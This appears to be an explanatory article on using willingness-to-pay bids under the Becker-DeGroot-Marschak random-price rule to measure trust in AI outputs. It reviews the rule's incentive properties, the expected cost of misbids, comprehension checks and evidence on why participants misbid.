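# Willingness-to-pay bidding as a measure of trust in AI outputs

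## Trust, reliance and the reason for asking people to pay

Willingness-to-pay bidding is a way of measuring how far people trust an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers ask participants for the most they would pay for a piece of the system's work, known as their willingness to pay (WTP), and then use the answers to determine real purchases. The payment rule in many of these studies comes from a 1964 paper by Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak. Researchers in behavioural economics and human–computer interaction now apply it to AI-drawn diagrams, stock forecasts, written text and subscriptions to AI assistants, hoping that real payments will reveal something that questionnaires miss.

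Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, ran a study of this kind with 577 adults in the United States. Each participant first watched an AI tool make ten attempts at drawing a diagram from a written prompt, some of which failed. The participant then saw a sketch of a new diagram and could pay to have the tool try to draw it, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. Everyone had the same amount to spend and entered the most they would pay. The computer picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price. Leaving aside attitudes to risk, a bid of $0.25 makes sense only if the participant thinks the tool will succeed at least half the time, since they risk losing 25 cents for a chance at 50.

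Whether such a bid measures trust depends on what trust is, and the literature does not use the word in one way.

### Trust and reliance

In most of this research, trust is a state of mind. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on positive expectations of how another will act. Applied to AI, this means a willingness to depend on a system when the person would lose something if it failed. Asking a chatbot for a limerick requires no trust, because the person loses nothing if the limerick is bad. Reliance is what the person does, such as buying, using or following the system's output.

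Economists often treat trust and reliance as the same thing. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under vulnerability, uncertainty and limited control. This usage makes a bid trust more or less by definition, so nobody can ask how much of the bid is trust and how much is something else, which is a good reason to define the two terms separately.

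Trust and reliance can differ in ordinary life too. Suppose an accountant has an AI tool that summarises contracts, and she believes that one summary in five contains a mistake. A mistake costs her about $50 to put right. To check a summary, she would have to read the contract herself, which would take an hour that she values at $60. An unchecked summary therefore costs her $10 on average (a fifth of $50), and a checked one costs $60. So she uses the summaries unchecked, even though she says she doesn't trust them. If checking took a minute instead of an hour, she would check every summary, but her opinion of the tool would be the same.

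There is some evidence that people behave like the accountant. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on people's use of flawed AI answers, cues that make checking easier, such as cited sources, prompt scrutiny most reliably. A generic warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change people's use of diagnostic advice.

Convenience and embarrassment, like the difficulty of checking an answer, can make people's reliance on a source differ from their trust in it. The eight computer science graduate students interviewed in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) doubted AI's competence but used it heavily. One called it "terrible at math" but also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. The interviews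 show that this happens, but eight are too few to show how common it is. Checking an answer doesn't necessarily indicate distrust, either. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that people check chatbots' answers out of habit, more or less independently of trust, because checking is often quick.

Researchers also ask whether reliance is appropriate, since more reliance is not better in itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses a strict definition, in which people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. In each case, accepting incorrect advice is overreliance and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. A looser definition, in which overreliance means depending on a system more than its performance justifies, suits bids better because people usually bid before they see the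 output.

The strict and loose counts can give different results. Suppose a tool is right nine times in ten, and a user is right six times in ten and can't tell which of the tool's answers are wrong. If she always follows the tool, she overrelies on it in one answer out of ten by the strict count. By the loose count she doesn't overrely at all, and following the tool less would only make her less accurate.

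In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI assistant, and could then change their answers. In one condition, the researchers set up the assistant to be consistently wrong. It still persuaded participants who never learned the correct answers 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently helpful assistant. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them only 21% of the time. People could evidently learn to discount a bad adviser, but they had little to learn from unless they were shown the correct answers.

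### Surveys, stated confidence and observed use

Researchers had other ways to measure trust and reliance before they turned to bids. The most direct is to ask people. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked programmers how much they trust the output of AI tools in their work. Of the 14,304 who answered, 48% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" and 12% said they did not trust it for most work tasks. In the same survey, 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. Academic studies more often ask people to rate their agreement with a set of statements on a numbered scale. One statement in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, "Using AI increases my productivity", is about usefulness, which is close to trust but not the same.

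Survey results depend on which answers people can choose. By Stack Overflow's count, the share of developers with some level of trust in AI output rose from 31% to 87% in a year. But *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (Stack Overflow, 2025), which announced the earlier results, grouped people who trusted AI tools "highly" or "somewhat". The newer total also includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks or only when they can check its output. Some of the rise may well be real, but the two figures can't show how much.

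A more basic complaint is that survey respondents give up nothing by ticking a high number. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of what people will pay for AI-written text, argues that rating scales therefore predict behaviour poorly, though they measure attitudes well enough, and uses bids instead.

Stated confidence is a narrower measure, a person's own report of how likely they, or the AI, are to be right. A typical item asks "How likely is it that this answer is correct?" and provides a slider from 0% to 100%. Jones and colleagues had participants rate their own answers before and after the advice, so that a change in confidence could show the advice's influence even when the answer stayed the same. Because stated confidence is a probability, researchers can compare it with how often the answers are right. When 90 students tried out the questions for that study, their confidence averaged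 64% and their accuracy 47%.

A confidence rating doesn't capture how a person's willingness to depend on an AI changes with the stakes. Someone who thinks an AI is 80% likely to be right may follow it in a pub quiz but refuse to follow it on the dose of a medicine. The rating can also have no consequences for the participant, as in a survey, though researchers can pay for accuracy. Anthis and colleagues, for example, gave participants $0.10 each time they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed.

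The remaining approach is to watch what people do. The crudest version counts how often their final answers match the AI's, but this credits the AI with every answer the person would have given anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore looks only at disagreements, and defines the level of reliance as

Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer).

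If a person and an AI differ on eight of 20 questions, and the person ends up with the AI's answer on six of those eight, reliance is 6/8, or 0.75.

For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, built on an exercise that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant (the judge) makes a first estimate, sees an estimate from an adviser, and then gives a final one. The shift rate is how far the person moved, as a share of the distance to the advice:

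shift rate = (final − first) / (advice − first).

Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, used it with forecasts of stock prices. Say a participant first predicts a price of 100, sees an algorithm's forecast of 110, and settles on 108. The shift rate is 8/10, or 0.8, which is about the average they found for algorithmic advice. A rate of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a rate of 1 means they adopted it in full.

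The fraction is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. With advice of 101 and a final forecast of 103, the same participant would score 3, and if the advice were exactly 100, the score would be undefined. About a tenth of the observations in that study fell outside the range from 0 to 1, and the main analysis excluded them.

The exercise also needs a clear sequence of estimate, advice and revision, which Ibrahim and colleagues point out that conversations with a chatbot rarely have. A user may accept a chatbot's framing of a problem, reject its facts and rewrite its conclusion over a dozen exchanges, so there is no single moment of acceptance to measure.

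Much of the older evidence on people and algorithms comes from this sort of exercise, and the findings conflict. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported what they called algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms the human alternative. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people making numerical predictions gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. Irlenbusch treats both patterns as dependent on context, which seems right, since neither has displaced the other.

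Many bidding studies test these findings with money. Hanaki and colleagues predicted, based on the work on aversion, that participants would pay more for experts' forecasts than for an algorithm's, but participants did not. Anthis and colleagues expected mistakes on easy diagrams to lower bids more than mistakes on hard ones, but this did not happen either.

### What a price might add

In most judge-advisor experiments the advice is free, and people can follow free advice without valuing it. For example, a participant who believes that nobody can forecast share prices might have no faith in her own guess either, and so copy the algorithm's number. Her shift rate would be 1, but she would pay nothing for the next forecast. Hanaki and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, investors and patients often have to decide whether advice is worth its fee before they can decide whether to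 follow it.

Paying for a tool makes the buyer vulnerable, because they lose money if it fails. Vulnerability is part of the definition of trust, and other measures tend to leave it out. The bid is also an amount, so it can show that a person values one tool twice as much as another, where a yes-or-no choice would show only that they would use both.

This works only if people bid what they think. A payment rule is incentive-compatible when people do best by reporting their true value or belief. Under the random-price rule, the bid determines whether a person buys but doesn't affect the price. The instructions in *PRISM-X* (2026), where people bid for weekly subscriptions to AI assistants, tell participants that if they bid too low they may miss something they would have valued, and if they bid too high they may pay more than it is worth to them. Without real transactions, this incentive to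 bid accurately disappears. *Artificial Aesthetics* criticises surveys but concedes that its own bids should be treated as hypothetical or only weakly incentivised.

Researchers can also measure willingness to accept (WTA), the lowest payment for which a person would give something up or take something on. In one task in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants state the smallest guaranteed payment they would take in exchange for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of $3. Someone who would accept $1.20 for the ticket, which is worth $1.50 on average, is showing caution about risk. Their answer doesn't measure trust in AI, because the lottery doesn't involve any.

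The same caution can affect a bid for an AI's work. Suppose three people in the diagram experiment all think the tool has a 60% chance of success. The attempt is worth 30 cents on average to each of them. One dislikes gambling and bids 20 cents. Another is curious to see what the tool will draw and bids 35. A third mistakes the rule for haggling and opens at 10. The highest bid is three and a half times the lowest, although all three hold the same belief about the tool.

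*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which asked people what they would pay for AI help in different parts of life, also found only a weak link between trust and price. For each one-unit rise in trust on the study's scale, the odds of being willing to pay anything were about 1.5 times as high, and expected savings had an effect of similar size. Among those who would pay something, trust had no significant association with the amount. The median monthly price was $8.99 for workplace support and $2 for mental health and emotional support. People may trust AI more for work than for emotional support, or they may just be willing to pay more for help that earns them money.

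## How the random-price rule rewards an honest bid

The participant who bid 10 cents for a drawing attempt worth 30 cents to him was treating his bid as an opening offer. This makes sense in ordinary haggling, where a buyer who names a high price may end up paying it. The payment rule that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964 removes this reason for bidding low, because the bid does not set the price.

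The researcher gives the participant some money, called an endowment. The participant states a bid, the most she would pay for the item. A computer then draws a price at random from a range she knows in advance. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she buys the item at the drawn price and keeps the rest of the endowment. If her bid is lower, she doesn't get the item and keeps all the money.

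In *Artificial Aesthetics*, the endowment was a $15 bonus and the item was premium access to whichever of four language models the participant preferred. The price was equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $15. A participant who bid $6 would pay $2 for access if the price was $2, and would buy nothing if it was $9.

### Why an honest bid is best

Suppose an attempt at a diagram is worth 30 cents to a participant, so she would buy it at any price below that and refuse at any price above. This value reflects her caution about gambling and her curiosity about the tool as well as her trust in it. The rule gives her a reason to bid the full 30 cents.

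Suppose she bids 40 cents for something worth 30 to her. If the price comes out below 30, she buys at that price, just as she would have with an honest bid. If it comes out above 40, she doesn't buy in either case. The overbid matters only when the price lands between 30 and 40, because she then pays more than the thing is worth to her. At a price of 36 cents, for example, she loses 6.

Now say she underbids, at 20 cents. Prices below 20 and above 30 again lead to the same result as an honest bid. But if the price is 24 cents, she misses a purchase that would have left her 6 cents better off. Bidding too high or too low can hurt her but never help her, so she doesn't need to guess which prices are likely. Economists call honest bidding a dominant strategy here because it does at least as well as any other bid at every price.

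The argument would fail if she had to pay her own bid. An honest bid would then gain her nothing, since she would pay 30 cents for something worth 30 cents to her. If prices were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to M, a bid of b would buy the item with probability b/M and gain her v − b, where v is her value. Her expected gain, (v − b)b/M, is largest when b is half of v, so she should bid 15 cents. A researcher could double every bid to recover the values, but only if every participant had done this calculation and none of them minded risk.

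*The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (Späth, 2023) names Edi Karni and Zvi Safra (1987) and John Horowitz (2006) among the economists who doubt that the rule works even in theory. The proof considers each price separately and assumes that someone who would pay 28 cents in a shop is equally happy to pay 28 cents after a random draw. But a person who feels cheated at 28 cents because the draw could have produced 3 might prefer to bid less. For items worth a few cents, this seems a smaller problem than the weak incentive.

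### What a misbid costs

The proof shows that an honest bid is best, but not by how much. To find out, let the price p be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to M. The participant buys at every price up to her bid b and gains v − p each time, so her expected gain is

(1/M) ∫₀ᵇ (v − p) dp = (vb − b²/2)/M.

An honest bid (b = v) brings in v²/(2M). Subtracting the first amount from the second gives the expected cost of a misbid:

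v²/(2M) − (vb − b²/2)/M = (b − v)²/(2M).

With M = $0.50 and v = $0.30, an honest bid gains 9 cents on average, while a bid of $0.25 gains 8.75 cents on average. The difference is a quarter of a cent because the low bid matters only if the price lands between 25 and 30 cents, which happens one time in ten, and the missed gain is then 2.5 cents on average.

Because the formula squares the error, small misbids cost little. Any bid from 20 to 40 cents costs this participant at most one cent, and even the haggler's bid of 10 cents costs only 4 cents.

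This gives people little reason to think hard. Deciding whether the attempt is worth 25 cents or 30 might take half a minute. At the £12 an hour that participants earned in *PRISM-X*, that time is worth 10 pence, many times the quarter of a cent at stake, so a sensible participant might well round to 25. If people are as likely to err upwards as downwards, the average of several hundred such bids will still be about right, though we can't learn much about any one person from their bid. Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If everyone bids 5 cents too low, the average will be 5 cents too low however many people take part, and each of them will lose just a quarter of a cent by it.

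Larger stakes make a misbid cost more, but they also make the study more expensive. If the researcher multiplies every amount by ten, the equivalent misbid ($2.50 for something worth $3) costs the bidder 2.5 cents, and the study spends ten times as much on endowments.

A cheaper option is to change which prices are likely. Lusk, Alexander and Rousu (2007) compared several incentive-compatible rules and showed that the expected cost of a misbid depends on the distribution of prices and on the person's own value. In an earlier version of this work, Lusk, Alexander and Rousu (2004) found that the random-price rule gives the strongest incentive when prices follow a bell curve centred on the value the researcher expects the person to have. This is because a misbid costs money only when the price falls between the bid and the value. If all prices fell between 20 and 40 cents, bidding 25 for something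 worth 30 would cost about 0.6 cents on average instead of 0.25. But someone with a value of 45 cents could then bid 40 or 50 with the same result, so the narrower range makes the measurement less precise for people with unusual values, even as it improves precision for typical people.

### What has to be true for the rule to work

The price must not depend on the bid, and the bidder must not know it beforehand. Goethe tried a similar scheme on a publisher in 1797, but it failed to meet the second condition. He left a sealed minimum price for a new poem with his lawyer and invited the publisher to make an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the sealed price, the publisher would pay the sealed price. The lawyer revealed the figure, so Goethe never found out the most the publisher would have paid.

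The version in *PRISM-X* is closer to Goethe's than to the 1964 rule. Participants bid against the researchers' "cost price" for providing an AI assistant rather than a random price. An honest bid is still the best one, because the bid doesn't affect the cost price. But someone who is sure that a week of the service costs about $3 has no reason to care whether she bids $5 or $8, since she expects to pay $3 either way. She would have a reason to care if the price were drawn at random from a wide range.

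The bid should also have no other effect that the bidder cares about. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had participants bid to play a redesigned computer game for at least a minute instead of a plain version, and paid each human designer a bonus equal to the bid. A participant might therefore bid more than the game was worth to her, as a gift to its designer. To check this, they told some participants that their bids would go to the designer and others that they would not. They found no difference between the two groups in how much people bid for human-made games relative to AI-made ones.

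In that study, participants really paid for the games they chose to play. Real payment is a further condition that studies of AI often fail to meet. *Artificial Aesthetics* described the random-price rule to participants but never carried out the trades. *PRISM-X* promised access to successful bidders, but later explained that technical and ethical constraints made it impossible to supply the subscriptions. Anyone who believed the promise had the same incentive while bidding as in a real sale, but researchers can't easily tell who believed it. Participants who learn that such a promise wasn't kept may also be more doubtful in the next study.

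The range of prices has to cover the values that people could plausibly hold, including values that the researcher thinks are too high. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, sold a label guaranteeing that an AI shopping assistant would not leak the buyer's data. They calculated that the label's monetary value was at most 15 coins (50 coins made a dollar), but set the range from 0 to 30 to allow for bids that reflected other concerns. People who had already used the assistant bid 17.7 coins on average, which a range that stopped at 15 would have hidden.

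Finally, the proof assumes that bidders know what the item is worth to them, which is a strong assumption when the item is an unfamiliar AI system. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) consider a company that wants to forecast demand for GPT-5 before its release. Consumers would need to put in some effort to find out how useful the model would be to them, and the random-price rule does little to reward that effort.

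Suppose a consumer thinks that an upgrade is equally likely to be worth $0 or $10 to her, and the price may fall anywhere from $0 to $10. Without investigating, her best bid is $5, which will be either $5 too high or $5 too low. By the misbid formula, the expected cost of this error is 25/20, or $1.25, so she will probably not bother to test the product properly if that would take an hour.

Ignorance of this kind doesn't always average out over many people. Camara and colleagues give an example that runs roughly like this. Half of all consumers would get $1 of value from a product and half would get nothing, so the average value is 50 cents. Everyone sees the same free demonstration, which is equally likely to be honest or slick. An honest demonstration impresses only the people the product suits, while a slick one impresses everybody. Viewers can't tell which kind they saw, and finding out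 would cost them more than $1. An impressed viewer works out that the product has a two-in-three chance of suiting her, so she bids 67 cents. An unimpressed viewer bids nothing. The average bid is therefore 67 cents if the demonstration was slick and about 33 cents if it was honest. Neither average is 50 cents, even though everyone bid honestly on what they knew, and recruiting more people doesn't correct the error.

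Camara and colleagues propose adding a bonus for participants who, before bidding, accurately predict the average bid of the others. A large enough bonus makes it worth learning about the product, because a person's own value is a clue to everyone else's. In theory, this can recover the average value among informed consumers, but it needs very large samples and potentially very large bonuses. Camara and colleagues also prove that no payment rule can offer a similar guarantee for some other quantities, such as the share of people who would buy at a given price.

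### Other ways to ask

The random-price rule most closely resembles the second-price auction, in which several people submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. For each bidder, the highest rival bid is equivalent to the random price. It determines whether she buys and what she pays, and her own bid can't change it, so the same proof applies.

The economist William Vickrey justified honest bidding by comparing this auction with one in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. As *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) explains, a bidder in the rising auction only has to decide when to quit, and she can easily see that she should do so when the price reaches her value. Submitting a sealed bid amounts to choosing that quitting point in advance. Many people don't see this connection, so the two formats are not equivalent in practice, though they are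 in theory.

Auctions need groups, which is awkward when participants take part online at different times, and most bidders win nothing. They also give people with low values little incentive to bid accurately. Suppose a participant in a second-price auction faces four rivals whose bids are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50 cents. If the item is worth 45 cents to her, bidding 5 cents too low costs her about 0.6 cents on average, more than twice the penalty under the random-price rule. If it is worth only 10 cents to her, the same error costs less than a hundredth of a cent, because she was almost certain to lose anyway. Consistent with this, Lusk and colleagues found in an experiment that people with high values bid more accurately in the second-price auction than under the random-price rule. The weak incentive at low values is a drawback for measuring trust, since the people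 who value an AI's help least are often the ones a researcher wants to know about.

A price list replaces the bid with a series of yes-or-no choices, such as whether to buy at 5 cents, at 10 cents and at 15 cents. The computer picks one row at random and carries out the answer. Because each row is a simple purchase decision, participants can see that they should answer honestly without having to understand an auction. Erlei and colleagues used a list in another part of their experiment, where participants said whether they would accept each of 11 prices, from 50 to 150 coins, before learning which price a selling algorithm had set. Someone who accepts 120 and refuses 130 has a limit between the two, so the answer is precise only to 10 coins, or 20 US cents. Halving that gap would take 21 questions. A list therefore takes less time to explain than a bid but more time to answer, and participants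 sometimes give inconsistent answers, such as a yes at 15 cents after a no at 10.

With a take-it-or-leave-it offer, each participant sees one price and accepts or refuses. This is the easiest method to understand, since shops work the same way, and it takes seconds. But a yes at 20 cents shows only that the value to that participant is at least 20 cents. If the researcher gives each person a different random price between 0 and M, M times the share who say yes estimates the average value. With M at 50 cents and an average value of 30 cents, each answer counts as either 0 or 50 cents, which gives a standard deviation of about 24 cents. If people's true values have a standard deviation of 10 cents, it takes about 600 such answers to match the precision of 100 honest bids. Real bids also contain errors, so the true number is probably smaller, but the method still needs a large sample.

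The random-price rule can also measure willingness to accept. The participant starts with the item and names the lowest price at which she would sell it. If the random price is at least that high, she sells at the random price, and otherwise she keeps the item. She does best to name her true minimum, because a higher price could make her miss a sale she would have wanted, and a lower one could make her sell for less than the item is worth to her.

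Späth ran the selling version with 150 people and a virtual object. Anyone who kept the object received 60 units of experimental money, or 30 in a second group. The random price was a whole number from 0 to 100, so the best asking price was the object's value or one unit more, yet only 14 of the 150 people chose either. Errors cost as little here as on the buying side. Asking 50 for an object worth 30 costs about 2 units on average, or two euro cents.

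A selling study takes about as long as a buying study and needs no more people, but the item has to be something a participant can own and then give up. Access to an AI tool qualifies, but an answer she has already read doesn't, because she can't give it back. The range of prices is also harder to set, because a seller can ask for any amount, while a buyer can't bid more than her endowment.

### Explaining the rule to participants

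Most people have never bought anything under the random-price rule, so a study depends heavily on its instructions. The short instructions in Späth gave the object's value, the range of prices and what would happen in each case before participants named a price. They included no examples and no hint that bidding honestly was the best strategy.

The instructions in *PRISM-X* first tell participants that their pay for the study is fixed. Participants then state the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each of four AI assistants, and the system picks one of the four at random. A person who could end up with several subscriptions might bid less for each, since she would have little use for a second assistant. Because she can get only one, she can treat each bid as if it were the only one. If her bid for the chosen assistant is at least the cost price, she gets access at the cost price,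 and otherwise nothing happens. The instructions stress that "whatever bid you make will NOT affect our cost price", and explain how bidding too low or too high could hurt her.

Two comprehension checks follow. In the first, Alice bids $3, $7, $2 and $9 for models A to D, and the system picks model A, which costs $4. Does she get the subscription, and how much does she pay? She doesn't get it and pays nothing, because her bid for model A is below the price. Her high bids for models B and D make no difference. In the second, Bob bids $6, $4, $8 and $5, and the system picks model C, which costs $3. He gets the subscription and pays $3. Someone who thinks buyers pay what they bid would answer $8, so this question detects the most important misunderstanding.

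After each answer, participants immediately saw whether they were right, what the correct answer was and why, but they did not have to try again after a mistake. They read a short reminder before each round of bidding, then set their bids on sliders from $0 to $10 in one-cent steps. Participants bid about 50 cents less for each question they answered correctly about the amount owed, though the gaps between the models hardly changed.

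The checks test only whether participants know what will happen, which is different from knowing why they should bid honestly. A participant could answer every question about Alice and Bob correctly and still bid low in the hope of a bargain, because neither example mentions what a subscription is worth to the bidder. This would be easy to add. For example, if a week of model C is worth $6 to Bob but he bids $2, and the random price is $3, he misses a purchase that would have left him $3 better off.

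Erlei and colleagues addressed the same problem by telling participants that it was in their interest to state their true willingness to pay, and by showing them the chance of buying at each possible bid. A bid of 15 coins out of 30, for example, would succeed half the time. Telling people to be honest is quick, but they have to take the researcher's word that honesty is in their interest.

Researchers could also describe the rule as a rising price. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), which used language models as the bidders, kept the rules of a second-price auction but described each bid as the price at which the bidder would drop out as the price on a clock rose. The same wording would suit a random price. Participants could imagine the price of the AI's help rising from zero and enter the price at which they would drop out.

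## Why people misbid, and what can be done

Researchers can't tell whether a bid for an AI's work matches what the work is worth to the bidder, because only she knows that. To test how well people bid under the random-price rule, economists use items with an induced value, which is a value the economists set themselves. If a participant can exchange a card for $2 in cash, the card is worth $2 to her whatever her tastes, so any bid other than $2 is a misbid.

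### When the researcher knows the right answer

In the best-known test, Cason and Plott gave students in a classroom a card worth $2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it back (*Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, 2012; final version 2014). The random price could fall anywhere from $0 to an upper limit, which varied between $4 and $8. The best asking price was $2, but only 41 of 245 students (17%) came within five cents of it. On average, students asked for too much, and they asked for more when the limit was higher.

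Cason and Plott concluded that many students had mistaken the rule for an ordinary auction, in which a seller receives the price she asks. Someone who believes this should ask for more than the card's $2 value, since selling at $2 would gain her nothing. If prices are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to a limit M, a seller who asks for a has a 1 − a/M chance of selling, and she expects a sale to gain her a − v, where v is the card's value. Her expected gain, (a − v)(1 − a/M), is largest when a is halfway between v and M. She should ask $3 if the limit is $4, and $5 if it is $8. The mistake could explain both the high asking prices and their dependence on the limit.

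This was awkward for behavioural economics, where researchers had often found that people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Many attributed the gap to owners' attachment to their possessions. Cason and Plott warned that confusion about the rule could produce the same gap.

In 2015, Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber replied with an experiment on 139 students in Zurich, half of them buyers and half sellers. The students first traded a card worth 8.50 Swiss francs, answering yes or no at each of 21 prices from 0 to 20 francs. They also had to work out what they would earn at every price, and got a bonus of 2 francs if they were all right the first time. This time 98 of the 139 made the best choices, and the 16 buyers who erred split evenly between paying too much and too little. The students then traded a box of chocolates. Among the 81 who had made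 no mistakes of any kind, sellers wanted 7.64 francs on average and buyers offered 4.63. The gap between selling and buying prices can therefore occur without confusion, though confusion may well add to it. So the price people would accept to give up an AI tool measures something different from the price they would pay to get it, even when everybody understands the rule.

The share of people who bid correctly varies widely between tests. *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects* (Bull, Courty, Doyon and Rondeau) found 8%. *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation* (Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman, 2024) found 15.5% among 2,575 Americans online. Späth found 9%, but cites a field experiment in Uganda in which about 86% of bids were rational. The people and the items differed, but the size of the spread suggests that how researchers run the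 task matters a great deal.

Most of these tests had people selling, while most studies of AI have them buying. A buyer who wrongly expects to pay her own bid is likely to bid too little. But in *PRISM-X*, participants who understood the payment better bid less than the others, so this mistake can't have been the main source of error there. The selling tests show that people misbid badly, but we can't tell from them how far, or in which direction, buyers of AI help misbid.

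### When an honest person might still misbid

Some misbids may not be mistakes. Karni and Safra object to the rule because its proof takes each price separately, a step that can fail when the item for sale is itself a gamble. An AI tool's attempt is such an item because it may not succeed.

The step relies on a principle that economists call independence. If you prefer A to B, you should still prefer A to B when there is some chance that you will get something unrelated instead. Many people would take $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40, but a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. This violates independence, because the second pair is the first with a three-in-four chance of getting nothing added to both options. People accept a lower average payoff to be certain of getting it, but a bit more risk bothers them less when neither option is certain.

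The AI drawing tool in the earlier example has a 60% chance of earning the buyer 50 cents. If a researcher offered an attempt for 22 cents, a participant might refuse because she would be trading certain money for a gamble. Under the random-price rule, any bid above zero makes her final earnings uncertain anyway, so she might bid 25 cents. The researcher would then conclude that she trusts the tool more than her everyday choices would suggest. Other violations of independence could lower her bid instead.

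The objection is weaker if people consider each price as if it were the only one. Drichoutis and colleagues review mixed evidence on whether they do. For example, David Freeman and Guy Mayraz found that people took more risks when a choice appeared in a list than when it appeared alone.

Horowitz extended the doubt to ordinary goods, whose buyers may also care which other prices were possible. Consistent with this, Tymula, Woelbert and Glimcher (2013) found in *Flexible valuations for consumer goods as measured by the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism* that people's bids for consumer goods depended on the distribution of prices they had seen. But with consumer goods, we can't tell whether such people have unusual preferences or are confused.

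A card worth a fixed sum is a cleaner test. Whatever the price turns out to be, the seller ends up with at least as much money by asking exactly what the card is worth as by asking any other amount, so neither objection gives her a reason to misbid.

### What moves bids when it shouldn't

The range of possible prices has a large effect on bids, though it should not affect an honest one. In *BDM Variance Pre-Analysis Plan*, Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2025) described an experiment in which each participant would price a $3 card three times, with the highest possible price at $4, $6 and $12. Their plan for a follow-up, *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), gives the results. The last column below shows what a seller should ask if she wrongly expects to receive her own asking price.

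| Highest possible price | Middle of the range | Average asking price | Best price for a mistaken seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $2 | $2.68 | $3.50 |
| $6 | $3 | $3.41 | $4.50 |
| $12 | $6 | $5.45 | $7.50 |

Doubling the limit from $6 to $12 raised the average asking price by 60%, for a card that anyone could exchange for exactly $3. Mistaking the rule for an ordinary auction can't be the whole explanation, because a seller who made that mistake should never ask less than $3, and the average was below $3 when the limit was $4. The averages follow the middle of the range more closely, rising by about 70 cents for each dollar that the middle rose. People who are unsure what to enter may choose prices closer to the middle of the range.

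Horlick and colleagues first suspected that people misbid out of caution. A seller who asks for the highest possible price is almost certain to keep the card and receive $3, while an honest seller could receive anything from $3 to $12. A very cautious person might prefer the certain amount, but she would have to dislike variation so much that she gave up a chance of more money with no risk of receiving less. To test this explanation, they measured attitudes to risk with a game in which participants collect boxes worth ten cents each and lose everything if one contains a bomb. Attitudes to risk did not predict how far people's asking prices moved.

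The value of the card also seems to affect accuracy. In the experiment by Drichoutis and colleagues, people priced cards worth $1 and $3, with limits of $4, $5 and $6. With the $6 limit, the average error was about as large as the value of the $1 card, but less than a quarter of the value of the $3 card. Higher stakes may not explain this difference, because $3 is the middle of the range from $0 to $6, and people who drift to the centre will price that card correctly by accident. With the $4 limit, the two cards are equally far from the middle, and the average error was about 60 cents for both.

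Horlick and colleagues designed the follow-up to isolate the effect of position. It kept the range at $0 to $12 and varied the card's value among $3, $6 and $9, with a target of 75 participants in late February 2026. They predicted that people would ask too much for the $3 card, too little for the $9 card and about the right amount for the $6 card. The plan predates the trial, so it doesn't include the trial's results.

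The range effect makes it risky to compare dollar amounts across studies of AI. Prices in *Artificial Aesthetics* ran from $0 to $15, while the sliders in *PRISM-X* stopped at $10. Participants in the first study might well have bid more even if both groups valued the same model equally.

The market prices of similar goods can also influence bids. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports 22 studies supporting the idea that naming a price makes people think of market prices. This has an advantage, since bids were less sensitive than choices to how the researcher framed the options. But someone bidding for a week's use of an AI assistant may start from subscription prices she has seen, which tell us little about her trust in the assistant.

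It is also hard to judge what a gamble, such as a 60% chance of 50 cents, is worth. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, argue that such complexity causes systematic errors in valuation, which a larger sample would not remove. If people who are unsure of a gamble's value also bid closer to the middle of the scale, they will bid too much for unreliable AI tools and too little for reliable ones.

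### Gambling with the researcher's money, and curiosity

Participants may gamble more freely with their endowment than with their own money because they see it as a windfall, especially if not buying means sitting through the study with nothing happening.

The closest evidence comes from auctions. In the 1980s, John Kagel and Dan Levin found that bidders often paid more for an item than it was likely to be worth. Robert Hansen and John Lott suggested that this could be rational, because bidders could not lose more than the small amount of cash in their experimental accounts. Kagel and Levin then repeated the experiment with larger balances, and people still overbid. In later work with John Ham and Steven Lehrer, Kagel gave bidders extra money at random and found that their cash balances did affect their bids, so the size of an endowment can matter even when it shouldn't.

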